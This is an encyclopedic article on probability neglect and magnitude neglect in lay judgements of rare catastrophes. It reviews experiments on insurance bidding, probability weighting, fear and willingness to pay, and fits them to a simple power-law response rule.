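# Probability neglect and magnitude neglect in lay judgements of rare catastrophes

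## What it means to neglect probability or magnitude

Some disasters, such as the collapse of a large dam or a reactor meltdown, are very unlikely in any given year but would kill a great many people. Since the 1970s, psychologists, economists and legal scholars have studied how the public judges such dangers. They have found that people tend to respond weakly both to how likely the disaster is (probability neglect) and to how many people it would kill (magnitude neglect). The two findings are compatible, although it might seem that a person who pays little attention to the odds of a catastrophe must be attending to its size. Explaining why they are compatible requires exact definitions, and those definitions need a reference point.

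### Expected harm

Hazard A is the collapse of a hypothetical dam, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 1,000 people. Hazard B is the collapse of a second dam, which has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 10,000. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm it would do. For both dams it is 0.01 deaths a year. This means that over a very long run of years each dam would average one death per century, though the deaths would all occur in the rare years when it collapsed.

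*The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson 2005) calculates expected deaths in two examples. If 200 deep-sea divers each face a 0.1% chance of dying in an operation, the expected number of deaths is 0.2. If another operation carries a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of an accident that kills one, the expected number is 0.05 plus 0.02, or 0.07. Engineers like this measure largely because they can add up the expected harm from every kind of accident a plant might have. The sum can also make the worst case look small. Hansson quotes a 1985 calculation in which the worst meltdown normally considered, with 50,000 deaths and a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor per year, accounts for only about two per cent of the average health effects of reactor accidents.

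A person whose concern followed expected harm would care equally about hazards A and B. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 risk of 1,000 deaths with a 1 in 10 risk of 10 deaths. Both have an expected toll of one death, but Hansson holds that there are moral reasons to regard one as more serious than the other. "Neglect" here therefore means a departure from concern proportional to expected harm, which may or may not be a mistake.

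### Neglect, severity weighting and catastrophe aversion

Probability neglect means responding to differences in probability much less than expected harm would require, or in the extreme not at all. Sunstein, the legal scholar who coined the term, illustrates it with money in *Probability Neglect* (2002). Someone might pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $900. The expected loss is only 90 cents, but a person who strongly dislikes risk could defend the price. Paying the same $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of that loss is much harder to defend, because the expected loss is under one cent. Sunstein writes that large differences in probability often do change what people do, but by far less than the standard theory predicts when emotions are strong.

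Magnitude neglect means responding much less to differences in the size of a harm, such as the number of deaths, than those differences warrant. Economists and psychologists also call it scope insensitivity. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert, Vastfjall and colleagues, 2015) applies the term to human lives, where concern for each individual falls as the number of people affected rises. A town shows magnitude neglect if it would pay $1 million to prevent one hazard and $1.1 million to prevent an equally likely hazard that would kill ten times as many people.

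Severity weighting means that how bad an outcome would be influences a judgement more than how likely it is. People sometimes confuse it with catastrophe aversion, which means counting many deaths in one event as worse than the same number spread over many events. Unlike severity weighting, catastrophe aversion requires attention to numbers, because it involves judging one accident with 1,000 deaths to be worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

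### A rule for comparing studies

Researchers in this field ask for very different things, from dollars to marks on a scale to support for a regulation. A simple rule puts the answers on one footing:

response is proportional to p^a × N^b

Here p is the probability of the event, N is the number of deaths, and the sensitivity exponents a and b measure how strongly the response depends on p and N respectively. A tenfold rise in probability multiplies the response by 10^a, which is ten if a = 1, about three if a = 0.5, and one, meaning no change, if a = 0. Sunstein's person who pays $100 in both cases has a = 0. If the same person had paid $100 against the larger risk and $50 against the smaller, a would be about 0.15, because the payment would have only doubled for a hundredfold increase in probability.

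The rule is a bookkeeping device and doesn't describe how people think, though its treatment of deaths has precedents. Psychologists who study the senses have long known that sensation grows as a power of the stimulus. In some studies of brightness the exponent is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks twice as bright. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) cites experiments that fitted the same kind of curve to the death tolls of wars and found an exponent of 0.32. At that value, a war with nine times the deaths seems about twice as great. (The paper gives "about three times", which would need an exponent of 0.5.) When the experimenters gave the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99. An exponent therefore describes how people respond to one way of putting the question, rather than a fixed trait of the person.

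Proposals for safety policy have used the same form with a larger exponent. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) criticizes such proposals, most of which make the social cost of an accident depend on the number of deaths raised to a power, commonly one above 1. Its main objection, which applies whatever the exponent, is that an accident is also a signal of future trouble, and the number of deaths does not capture that.

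With invented exponents, the main patterns look like this:

| Pattern | a | b | Effect of tenfold probability | Effect of tenfold deaths | Response to B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 1 | 1 | ×10 | ×10 | 1 |
| Probability neglect | 0.2 | 1 | ×1.6 | ×10 | 6.3 |
| Magnitude neglect | 1 | 0.3 | ×10 | ×2 | 0.2 |
| Both kinds of neglect | 0.2 | 0.2 | ×1.6 | ×1.6 | 1 |
| Catastrophe aversion | 1 | 1.3 | ×10 | ×20 | 2 |

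The last column shows a problem for study design. Hazard B is a tenth as likely as hazard A and ten times as deadly, so the response to B is 10^(b−a) times the response to A, a ratio that depends only on the difference between the exponents. Someone who multiplies correctly and someone who hardly notices either number will both report that the two dams trouble them equally. A person who is twice as troubled by B could be a careful reasoner with an aversion to catastrophe (a = 1, b = 1.3) or could be ignoring probability altogether and responding weakly to deaths (a = 0, b = 0.3). To tell these people apart, researchers have to vary the probability while holding the deaths fixed, and then vary the deaths while holding the probability fixed.

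The rule fails at thresholds, because a power curve is smooth and people often sort uncertain events into a few crude classes. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the examples "This will not happen" and "It is possible that this may happen", and thinks such attitudes often serve our limited minds better than exact probabilities do. Someone who puts hazard B in the first class and hazard A in the second will respond fully to A and not at all to B, and no value of a can produce both that jump and a flat response on either side of it. Averaging hides these jumps, because if many respondents have different thresholds, their mean payment rises smoothly with probability and the fitted exponent describes none of them.

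The threshold also depends on the stakes. Hansson imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether they may pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no. He had rounded the chance of a missed cartridge down to zero, but it matters again because a shot could kill him. In the rule, p and N contribute separately, so the rule cannot represent a case where the size of the harm decides whether the probability counts at all.

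### Why severity can dominate while numbers hardly register

The apparent paradox comes from overlooking the constant implied by "proportional to". The full rule is response = k × p^a × N^b, where k depends on the kind of harm. Being poisoned, irradiated or drowned may each have a different k, and a modest loss of money will have a much smaller one. Severity can therefore affect a judgement through both the kind of outcome (k) and the count (N).

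Suppose a person has a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, and responds twenty times as strongly to death by radiation as to death in a road accident. Making the radiation accident a thousand times less likely only halves this person's concern, and raising the toll from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles it. Switching from a road accident to radiation multiplies it by twenty. Severity dominates this person's judgement, even though the person barely distinguishes a thousand deaths from a million.

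*Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004) provides experimental support for this picture in a set of studies that contrast valuing something by feeling with valuing it by calculation. People who relied on feeling were sensitive to whether a thing was present or absent, but largely insensitive to how much of it there was. Value became "nearly a step function" of amount, jumping once and then staying almost level. People who calculated responded more evenly across the range. If the general result extends to hazards, which is an inference, the thought that a mass death of some particular horrible kind could happen would produce the jump, and a far higher toll would add little.

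This also explains how two researchers can study the same public and reach opposite conclusions. One finds that severity matters enormously when the type of harm varies, while the other finds that the number of deaths matters very little within a single type.

### Belief, rated risk and demand for action

Whichever quantity a researcher varies, the answer depends on what the study asks respondents for. Some studies ask for a belief about how likely an event is, and others ask for a rating of how big the "risk" is. Others ask what respondents want done, either how strongly they want the risk reduced (demand for mitigation) or the most they would pay to remove or reduce it (willingness to pay). Expected harm sets a standard of a = b = 1 for both demand for mitigation and willingness to pay. A belief about likelihood should follow p and ignore N, so b = 0 is a correct answer there.

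These measures can move in opposite directions. Lund, Nordfjærn and Rundmo (2012) found that younger people judged accidents more probable and were more worried about injuries than older people, but demanded less mitigation. Respondents may also doubt the probabilities they are given. A respondent who is told that two hazards have chances of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 may suspect that the experts are wrong and privately put both at around 1 in 10,000. Equal demand for protection would then look like probability neglect to the researcher, even though the respondent is being consistent. Hansson points out that, for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be a dominant part of the danger.

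Ratings of "risk" are the most treacherous of the three, because the word has no single meaning. Hansson distinguishes five technical uses, and smoking supplies an example of each:

1. An unwanted event that may or may not happen. Lung cancer is a risk for smokers.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is a health risk.
3. The probability of the event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%.
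4. The expected harm, in the sense defined above. The total risk from smoking exceeds that from any other cause that analysts have examined.
5. A situation in which the probabilities are known. Deciding whether to smoke is a "decision under risk".

Professional risk analysts usually use "risk" in the fourth sense. Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), traces this fairly recent usage to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants. He adds that, on the linguistic evidence, technical definitions have had virtually no effect on how people use the word outside technical work. Psychologists nonetheless compared lay ratings ("subjective risk") with calculated expected harm ("objective risk") and interpreted the difference as a fact about perception.

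The instructions in *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 study, left respondents much to interpret. Participants ordered thirty activities and technologies from least to most risky, gave the least risky a 10, and scaled the rest in proportion, so that a 200 meant twenty times as risky. Experts' ratings tracked annual deaths so closely that the researchers concluded that experts treated "risk" and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay ratings followed annual deaths only moderately, perhaps partly because lay people and experts meant different things by "risk".

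The same ambiguity may explain why people in Sjöberg (1999), *Consequences of perceived risk*, rated some trivial risks, such as catching a cold, at least as high as fatal ones, such as getting AIDS. If "risk" means probability, these ratings are sensible, and a b near zero does not indicate neglect. Sjöberg also found that demand for risk reduction followed mainly the severity of the consequences. Slovic (1999), in *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?*, disputed this, citing a large literature in which protective behaviour depends on both probability and severity.

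### Who counts as lay and who as expert

In practice, "lay" mostly means people researchers could recruit who had no professional connection with the hazard. *Rating the Risks* reported on three such groups: students, members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), and members of the Active Club. The students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty items, while the Active Club members ranked it eighth.

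The term "expert" is used even more loosely. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, knew of only one earlier study that had checked whether experts or lay people estimated the size of risks more accurately, and its experts were a mixed group of fifteen. Their own study compared insurance underwriters, as the experts, with university students. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine comparisons of experts with the public and warned that people may be called experts because of their role, whether or not their judgements are accurate. The groups often differ in other ways too. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, cite a study of the millennium bug in which 93% of the experts were men, against 63% of the lay sample, and 88% were highly educated,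 against 41%. Any gap between such groups' judgements could come from sex or schooling.

Thomson and colleagues tried to remove these differences by comparing 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all Turkish men from the same military academy. They called the trainees novices rather than lay people, because a lay person has no training in the field. They also point out that experts in some fields, such as weather forecasters, improve their judgement through quick, regular feedback, which people who assess rare accidents never get. Pilots at least have detailed accident reports to learn from. A dam with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of collapsing in any year has no record of past collapses to study, so an "expert" on it can only be someone who knows how dams fail or how to calculate the odds.

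## How people respond to very small probabilities

Many people never weigh a small probability because they don't ask what it is. In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001) describe an experiment in which people evaluated several risky business decisions and had to ask for any information they wanted. Only 22% asked for probabilities. Another group received precise probabilities, and fewer than 20% of them mentioned the word "probability" when explaining their reasoning.

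People who do consider a small probability tend to class the event as either "will not happen" or "might happen", and differences in probability within either class then have little effect. Both classes appear in experiments with only a few dollars at stake, so they do not require strong emotion.

### Flat payments for very different risks

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, studied whether lay people could tell a safer chemical plant from a more dangerous one. Respondents read the probability of a serious accident at a plant, in some cases alongside other risks, such as dying in a car accident.

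Sunstein reports that people offered, on average, about the same insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. They also offered about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. In each set the largest risk is about a hundred times the smallest, so premiums proportional to expected harm would have differed by about a factor of a hundred.

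Each respondent saw only one of these probabilities. That points to evaluability, the psychologist Christopher Hsee's idea that some numbers are hard to judge as good or bad when a person sees them alone. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues describe an example in which some people rated airport safety equipment that would save 150 lives, and others rated equipment that would save a given percentage of those lives. The equipment that would save 98% of the 150 lives got a higher rating than the equipment that would save all of them. People can tell that 98% is close to the maximum, but they have no similar scale for judging 150 lives.

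A risk of 1 in 1,000,000 is harder still to judge. Most people have never had to decide whether that is a lot for a chemical plant, and it looks as small as 1 in 100,000. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman concluded that people need fairly rich context before they can judge such differences. In particular, they recommended comparison scenarios at known points on the probability scale that evoke people's own feelings of risk. Someone who knows how an icy mountain road differs from a dry motorway, for instance, already has a feeling for two levels of danger and can place the plant relative to them. (Other formats that help are a separate subject.)

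On this explanation, a respondent who offers the same premium at 1 in 100,000 and at 1 in 10,000,000 might care a great deal about probability but have no idea which of the two numbers is alarming.

### Seeing several probabilities together

That does not fully explain the pattern, because people who see several probabilities at once do only a little better, even though anyone can see that 12 in 100,000 is more than 4 in 100,000. Sunstein cites a national survey by Jones-Lee and colleagues (1985) that asked the same people what they would pay to reduce various risks of death. More than 40% of respondents gave the same amount even when the probability changed a lot. In a 1995 study of serious road injuries by the same group, people offered only 20% more for a reduction of 12 in 100,000 than for a reduction of 4 in 100,000, although the larger reduction prevents three times as much expected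 harm. In the response rule, this gives an a of about 0.17.

Sunstein lists similar results for illness from oysters and for pesticide residues on fresh produce. In a study of hazardous waste, people were willing to pay less for larger reductions in risk.

Seeing two numbers together shows people which is larger, but not how much more the larger reduction is worth. Sunstein's explanation is that both risks still seem "small". Respondents may also start from a sum that feels reasonable for road safety and then raise it a little for the larger reduction, which would produce something like the 20%.

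All of these studies asked hypothetical questions, and Sunstein is cautious about extending their results to real purchases. Car prices do vary with the probability of serious injury, and risky jobs tend to pay more. Some attentive buyers and workers may be enough to move prices, even if most people neglect probability. Sunstein found no clear data on whether wages differ between jobs with a risk of 4 in 100,000 and jobs with a risk of 7 in 100,000.

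### Two responses to the same chance

Averages like these can hide people who respond in opposite ways. *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987) showed this with real money. The US Environmental Protection Agency funded the research because people living near hazardous waste sites often worried about risks that scientists considered tiny. The researchers used a bag of 100 poker chips to make the odds clear.

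Groups of eight economics students at the University of Colorado watched an experimenter count red and white chips into a bag. Each round, the experimenter drew one chip. Everyone gained $1 if it was white, and everyone without insurance lost $4 if it was red. Before each draw, the students bid for four insurance policies, which went to the four highest bidders at the price of the fifth-highest bid. A student's own bid decided whether they got a policy but not what they paid for it, so it made sense to bid exactly what the policy was worth to them.

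With one red chip in the bag, the expected loss was 4 cents, and the average bid was about two and a half times that. But few students bid near the average. About 25% bid zero, while the others bid at or well above the expected loss. At probabilities of 20% and higher, bids clustered around the expected loss, as standard theory predicts.

McClelland and colleagues explain the split as two mental steps. People face too many small risks to consider them all, so they first decide whether to dismiss ("edit") the risk. Anyone who doesn't dismiss it then starts from the full loss and adjusts downward to allow for the chance that it won't happen. They nearly always stop too soon. If L is the loss, p its probability and β the fraction by which the adjustment falls short, the bid B is

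B = pL + β(L − pL)

The researchers fitted one formula to the share of students who bid anything, 0.936 − 0.002/p, and another to the average bid of those who did, which gave β of about 2.3%. Multiplying the two reproduces the overall average:

| Probability of loss | Share bidding zero | Bid ÷ expected loss, among bidders | Bid ÷ expected loss, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
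| 20% | 7% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 26% | 3.4 | 2.5 |

When the probability is 1%, the correct bid is only 1% of the loss, so even a shortfall of 2.3% more than triples the bid.

The formula for bids may also explain the flat payments in the chemical plant experiments, if it still holds at much lower probabilities. As p approaches zero, so does pL, and the bid approaches βL, about 2.3% of the loss. For a $40 loss, the bid is about 92 cents at both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The formula for the share of bidders cannot hold at such low probabilities, because it reaches zero at about 1 in 470 and people in the chemical plant experiments offered money at far smaller risks.

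The two groups still bid differently after practice. McClelland and colleagues also ran more than 100 draws with a $40 loss and one red chip in the bag. The expected loss was 40 cents per draw, the most common bid was $1, and the next most common was zero. Students who always insured spent about $100 to avoid one expected loss of $40, and many of them went broke. The researchers described them as leaving "bewildered", knowing they had done something wrong but not what.

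Training may matter more than practice. When Camerer and Kunreuther ran insurance markets with students from Wharton decision science and finance classes, prices came close to expected loss even at low probabilities. McClelland and colleagues attribute this to the students' familiarity with expected value, although the two experiments also used different kinds of auction.

The split also appears when the sums are large. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, used large stakes and much smaller probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probabilities vague, fewer people refused to pay, and those who would pay offered more. Raising a vague probability a thousandfold had almost no effect on payments.

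McClelland and colleagues found two groups in a survey of people living near a California landfill. Many residents thought the landfill was about as dangerous as saccharin, while others thought the danger was closer to that of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. The researchers could not say that the worried group was wrong, because nobody knew the actual risk.

### Why many people don't insure against disasters

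Outside the laboratory, people who dismiss a risk are easier to see because they have no insurance. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against rare large ones. This is compatible with the chip experiment, where bids were highest relative to expected loss when the loss was rare. As the probability falls, fewer people want insurance, but those who still want it pay more than it is worth, so the number of buyers can fall while the average bid rises relative to expected loss.

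*Valuing Insurance Against Small Probability Risks* (Mankai, Marchand and Le, 2024) combined 38 studies of insurance against property damage and other financial losses. On average, people were willing to pay 87% of the expected loss. This could mean that most people undervalue insurance slightly, but the average would be about the same if 65% of people paid nothing and the other 35% paid two and a half times the expected loss. The difference matters for public policy because someone who would pay 87% of the expected loss will buy modestly subsidised insurance, while someone who has dismissed the risk won't buy it at almost any price. Mankai and colleagues observe that demand stays low even when premiums are below the expected loss, which fits the idea that some people dismiss the risk.

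Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people may sensibly dismiss a risk that could ruin them, because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort. A homeowner who expects the probability to be tiny may decide not to look it up, and so never considers insurance. On this account, the threshold below which people ignore a risk comes from the effort of finding out, which insurers or regulators can offset. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* infers from this that homeowners' beliefs about floods will probably be biased but should still bear some relation to the real risk.

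Search costs probably explain part of the gap in flood insurance. They can't explain why some students bid zero in the chip experiment, because those students were told the exact probability. They also don't fit well with what buyers report. A 1997 National Science Foundation release, *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage*, described research by Howard Kunreuther, who had led a survey of disaster insurance in the 1970s. It reported that the cost of insurance and the perceived likelihood of disaster mattered little in most people's decisions, and that most people thought disasters would not happen to them. According to the review by Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, people who did buy flood or earthquake cover in the 1970s said their most important reason was that someone else had bought it.

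The more recent *Flood insurance is a driver of population growth in European floodplains* models where households choose to live, and assumes that people generally disregard low-probability floods and choose not to insure. Yet in its settings, which come from empirical findings, households overestimate the probability of a flood about fivefold and underestimate the damage by about a fifth. The average household would then estimate its expected loss at about four times the true figure, and should be eager to insure. High average estimates and low demand for insurance could coexist if a minority with very high estimates pulls up the average while most people ignore the risk. People may also tell a surveyor that a flood is fairly likely and still never think about it when they pay their bills.

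*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 legal analysis, concludes from the evidence that people either round very small probabilities down to zero or greatly overweight them, which broadly matches the experiments. It adds that worry lowers the threshold at which people start paying attention to a very small risk, and so leads them to buy more insurance.

### The probability weighting function near zero

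Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes such departures from expected harm with a probability weighting function, a curve that turns a stated probability into the weight it gets in a choice. The usual finding, as summarised in *Exaggerated Risk*, is that people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little. The curve is shaped like an inverted S, steep near 0, flatter in the middle and steep again near 1.

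Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the curve for losses is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.69

With γ = 1 the weight would equal the probability. With γ = 0.69, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 4%. (Outcomes that stir strong feeling appear to need a flatter curve.)

For very small p, Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula reduces to roughly p^0.69, so cutting the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 should cut the weight by a factor of about 24. Respondents in the chemical plant experiments did not change their payments at all over that range. The curve therefore explains why people overpay at 1%, but not why they pay the same at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to gambles with probabilities of 1% and above, so its shape far below that is an extrapolation.

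In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people have a limited ability to understand extreme probabilities, so they either ignore highly unlikely events or overweight them. They concluded that the curve relating probabilities to the weights people give them is not well behaved near its ends. In the chip experiment, when the probability of a loss was 1%, about a quarter of the students gave the loss a weight of zero and the rest gave it an average weight of about 3.4%. A smooth curve through the overall average would give it a weight of 2.5%, which is too high for the first group and too low for the average of the second.

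The steepness near zero also explains why people pay a premium for complete safety. As Sunstein notes, they will pay far more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%, although both reductions are the same size.

Schley, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting Function*, attribute the shape of the curve to people sorting events into three categories, "not happening", "a chance" and "happening". At a 0% chance of a car crash, a person pictures an intact car. At any chance above zero they picture a crash, and the picture is much the same at 10% as at 20%. People's responses therefore change sharply between categories but little within one.

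Schley and colleagues argue that people can have more than three categories, with borders that depend on context. In preregistered experiments, they offered people pairs of gambles with equal expected value and tracked how choices changed as the probabilities rose. People were more sensitive to a difference that changed the first digit, such as 18% against 22%, than to an equal difference that did not, such as 12% against 16%. The researchers compare this to judging how full a glass is. A plain glass has only "empty" and "full" as landmarks, and people judge levels near those best. Adding a line at the halfway mark improves judgements near the line.

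Their experiments covered the range from 0% to 100%, so applying the idea to one in a million is an inference, though a plausible one. People have no familiar reference point between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000, so they would treat both as "a chance". The comparison scenarios that Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman recommended would then help by supplying reference points.

### Learning the odds from experience

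In most of the experiments so far, people received the probability as a number. Outside the laboratory they more often learn about rare events by living through years in which nothing happens, which tends to make them give those events too little weight. Psychologists study the difference by giving one group the odds of two gambles in writing, while another group learns them by pressing buttons and watching sample payouts. People who read the odds usually choose as though the rare outcome were more likely than it is, while those who sample usually choose as though it were less likely.

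People who learn about a rare event from experience tend to give it too little weight, in large part because they have seen few cases. If pressing a button has a 1% chance of producing an outcome, someone who presses it ten times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that outcome. A family living for thirty years beside a river that floods on average once in a hundred years has about a 74% chance of seeing no flood. People also tend to give recent outcomes more weight than older ones, and a rare event is usually not a recent one.

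Experience affects people even when they know the exact odds. In the chip experiment, students' concern drifted down during long runs of white chips and up after a red one, although the contents of the bag never changed. Similarly, Sunstein reports that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then declines steadily as memories fade. Some floodplain residents make the opposite mistake. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues report that it is not uncommon to hear them say they have just had their hundred-year flood and so won't have another for a while.

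Even frequent feedback can mislead people. The same review describes a simulation in which players could spend money to protect buildings from earthquakes. When the protection worked, players saw little damage, decided earthquakes weren't very dangerous and spent too little. When it didn't work, they blamed the damage on not having spent enough, and spent more.

It is unclear how much a stated probability still influences people who have had experience of this kind. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) studied a way of stating flood risk that may encourage people to insure. They leave open whether the effect lasts, partly because there is evidence that people sometimes ignore stated probabilities.

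People can learn almost nothing from experience about the odds of the rarest disasters. Someone who lives for fifty years below a dam with a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing in any year has a 99.95% chance of never seeing it fail. If a collapse were ten times as likely, they would still have a 99.5% chance of never seeing one.

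## How fear changes the weight given to probability

People respond weakly to small probabilities even when only a few dollars are at stake. Sunstein argues that they respond even more weakly when the outcome frightens them. In his account, intense emotion fixes attention on the bad outcome, and vivid pictures of disaster "crowd out" the thought that it is very unlikely. He thinks hope works the same way, and quotes a lottery player who dismissed odds of 1 in 76 million as "just a number".

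In the response rule k × p^a × N^b, fear could raise k, making people care more about a hazard at every probability, or lower a, making them less sensitive to how probable the hazard is. Only the second effect is probability neglect. Someone who would pay five times as much to avoid radiation sickness as to avoid a broken leg, whether the chance is 1% or 50%, dreads radiation sickness more but is just as sensitive to its probability.

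Much of the evidence that Sunstein cites concerns the multiplier k. In one study, people offered more for flight insurance against "terrorism" than for flight insurance against all causes, which include terrorism. In another, Sandman and colleagues told people about either radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to provoke outrage, or radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into basements and provokes little. At the same level of risk, people felt much more threatened by the waste, and outrage had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. If the exponent a is 0.1, however, making a hazard 4,000 times as likely multiplies concern by only about 2.3, so outrage would have to multiply it by about the same amount.

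Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report that a large difference in probability affected people's responses to radon but not to nuclear waste. People reacted to the waste in the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

Vivid images can also make a disaster seem more likely, because examples come to mind easily (the availability heuristic). Overestimating a probability in this way is different from neglecting it. Sunstein draws this distinction but concedes that in practice it is often hard to tell which one people are doing. Experiments that state the probability reduce this problem, although respondents may not believe the number.

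### Electric shocks and a $20 fine

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Each participant imagined an experiment that carried either a 1% or a 99% chance of a bad outcome. For some the outcome was a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and for others it was a $20 penalty. Everyone stated the most they would pay to avoid taking part.

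To avoid the fine, the median person would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid the shock, the median person would pay $7 and $10 at the same chances. The probability rose 99-fold in both cases, so the exponent a is ln(18)/ln(99), or about 0.63, for the fine, and ln(10/7)/ln(99), or about 0.08, for the shock.

At 99%, people would pay about half as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the fine, but at 1% they would pay seven times as much. A higher k cannot explain this, because it would multiply payments by the same factor at both probabilities. Prospect theory with a single weighting function cannot explain it either, because it gives a 1% chance of a shock the same weight as a 1% chance of a fine. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the shape of the weighting curve depends on the outcome. The curve is more strongly S-shaped for affect-rich outcomes, so people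 respond sharply when something impossible becomes possible or something likely becomes certain, but little to changes in between.

Evaluability, the difficulty of judging a number seen alone, doesn't explain the result. Each person saw only one probability, but 1% and 99% are easy to judge, and the people facing the fine responded to them. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) offered a more mundane explanation, that people can multiply a $20 fine by 1% but a shock has no dollar amount to multiply. This, more than strong feeling, may be why the amount people would pay to avoid the shock barely changed with its probability.

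Bodily reactions to a real shock also seem insensitive to its probability. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, cite a 1975 experiment in which people's hearts beat about as fast when a shock had a 50% chance of coming as when it was certain. Sunstein adds that such reactions do vary with the stated intensity of the shock. But decisions can depend on probability even when feelings do not. In a study of risky investments that Sunstein describes, the maximum price people would pay depended on the probabilities of gain and loss, while their reported worry hardly did.

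### Cancer from arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein tested the idea himself at probabilities closer to those of rare disasters. He asked 83 University of Chicago law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. They chose from $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, and $800 or more. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Half of the groups read only that the risk was of cancer, and the others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and would eat away at the internal organs.

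With the plain wording, the mean payment was $71.25 for the smaller risk and $194.44 for the larger. With the vivid wording, it was $132.95 and $241.30. The larger risk was ten times as probable as the smaller, so a is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the two payments, about 0.44 for the plain wording and 0.26 for the vivid.

The difference between 0.44 and 0.26 is in the direction Sunstein predicted but, as he acknowledges, is not statistically significant. In dollars, the tenfold rise in risk added almost the same amount to the mean payment under both wordings, $123 with the plain and $108 with the vivid. The overall averages imply groups of only 18 to 23 students, and Sunstein's published test implies a standard error of roughly $85 for the $15 gap. The experiment could therefore have missed a large effect of fear on a, or shown one by chance.

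Sunstein did find a significant effect of probability when he combined the two wordings. Making the risk ten times as likely roughly doubled payments, which gives an a of 0.33. The vivid wording raised overall payments from $129.61 to $188.33, but that increase was not significant. He suggests that the word "cancer" may be frightening enough on its own to have reduced the difference between the wordings.

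Sunstein and Zeckhauser repeated the experiment at Harvard Law School in 2008 and found a bigger contrast:

| Outcome | Payment at the lower probability | Payment at the higher probability | Rise in probability | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 fine (median) | $1 | $18 | ×99 | 0.63 |
| Electric shock (median) | $7 | $10 | ×99 | 0.08 |
| Cancer, plain wording, Chicago (mean) | $71.25 | $194.44 | ×10 | 0.44 |
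| Cancer, vivid wording, Chicago (mean) | $132.95 | $241.30 | ×10 | 0.26 |
| Cancer, plain wording, Harvard (mean) | $59.21 | $241 | ×10 | 0.61 |
| Cancer, vivid wording, Harvard (mean) | $211 | $250 | ×10 | 0.07 |

The Harvard groups were again very small. At a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, 19 students were in the plain group and 15 in the vivid one. With the vivid wording, the median payment was higher for the smaller risk ($200) than for the larger ($100), which is more likely to be noise than a real preference.

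Later summaries overstate these results. According to the abstract of *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), willingness to pay to remove the vividly described cancer risk "did not vary" despite the tenfold difference. But it rose by 81% at Chicago and 18% at Harvard, and a test on groups of this size can easily miss a real difference. The 2010 chapter gives the Chicago medians for the vivid wording as $100 and $200, while Sunstein's original table has $100 for both.

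### The film-star kiss and its replication

Rottenstreich and Hsee also tested their idea on a pleasant outcome. They asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When people imagined they were certain to get their choice, 35% preferred the kiss. When they imagined only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. If people weighted probability the same way for both prizes, lowering it would reduce the value of each by the same proportion, and preferences would not change.

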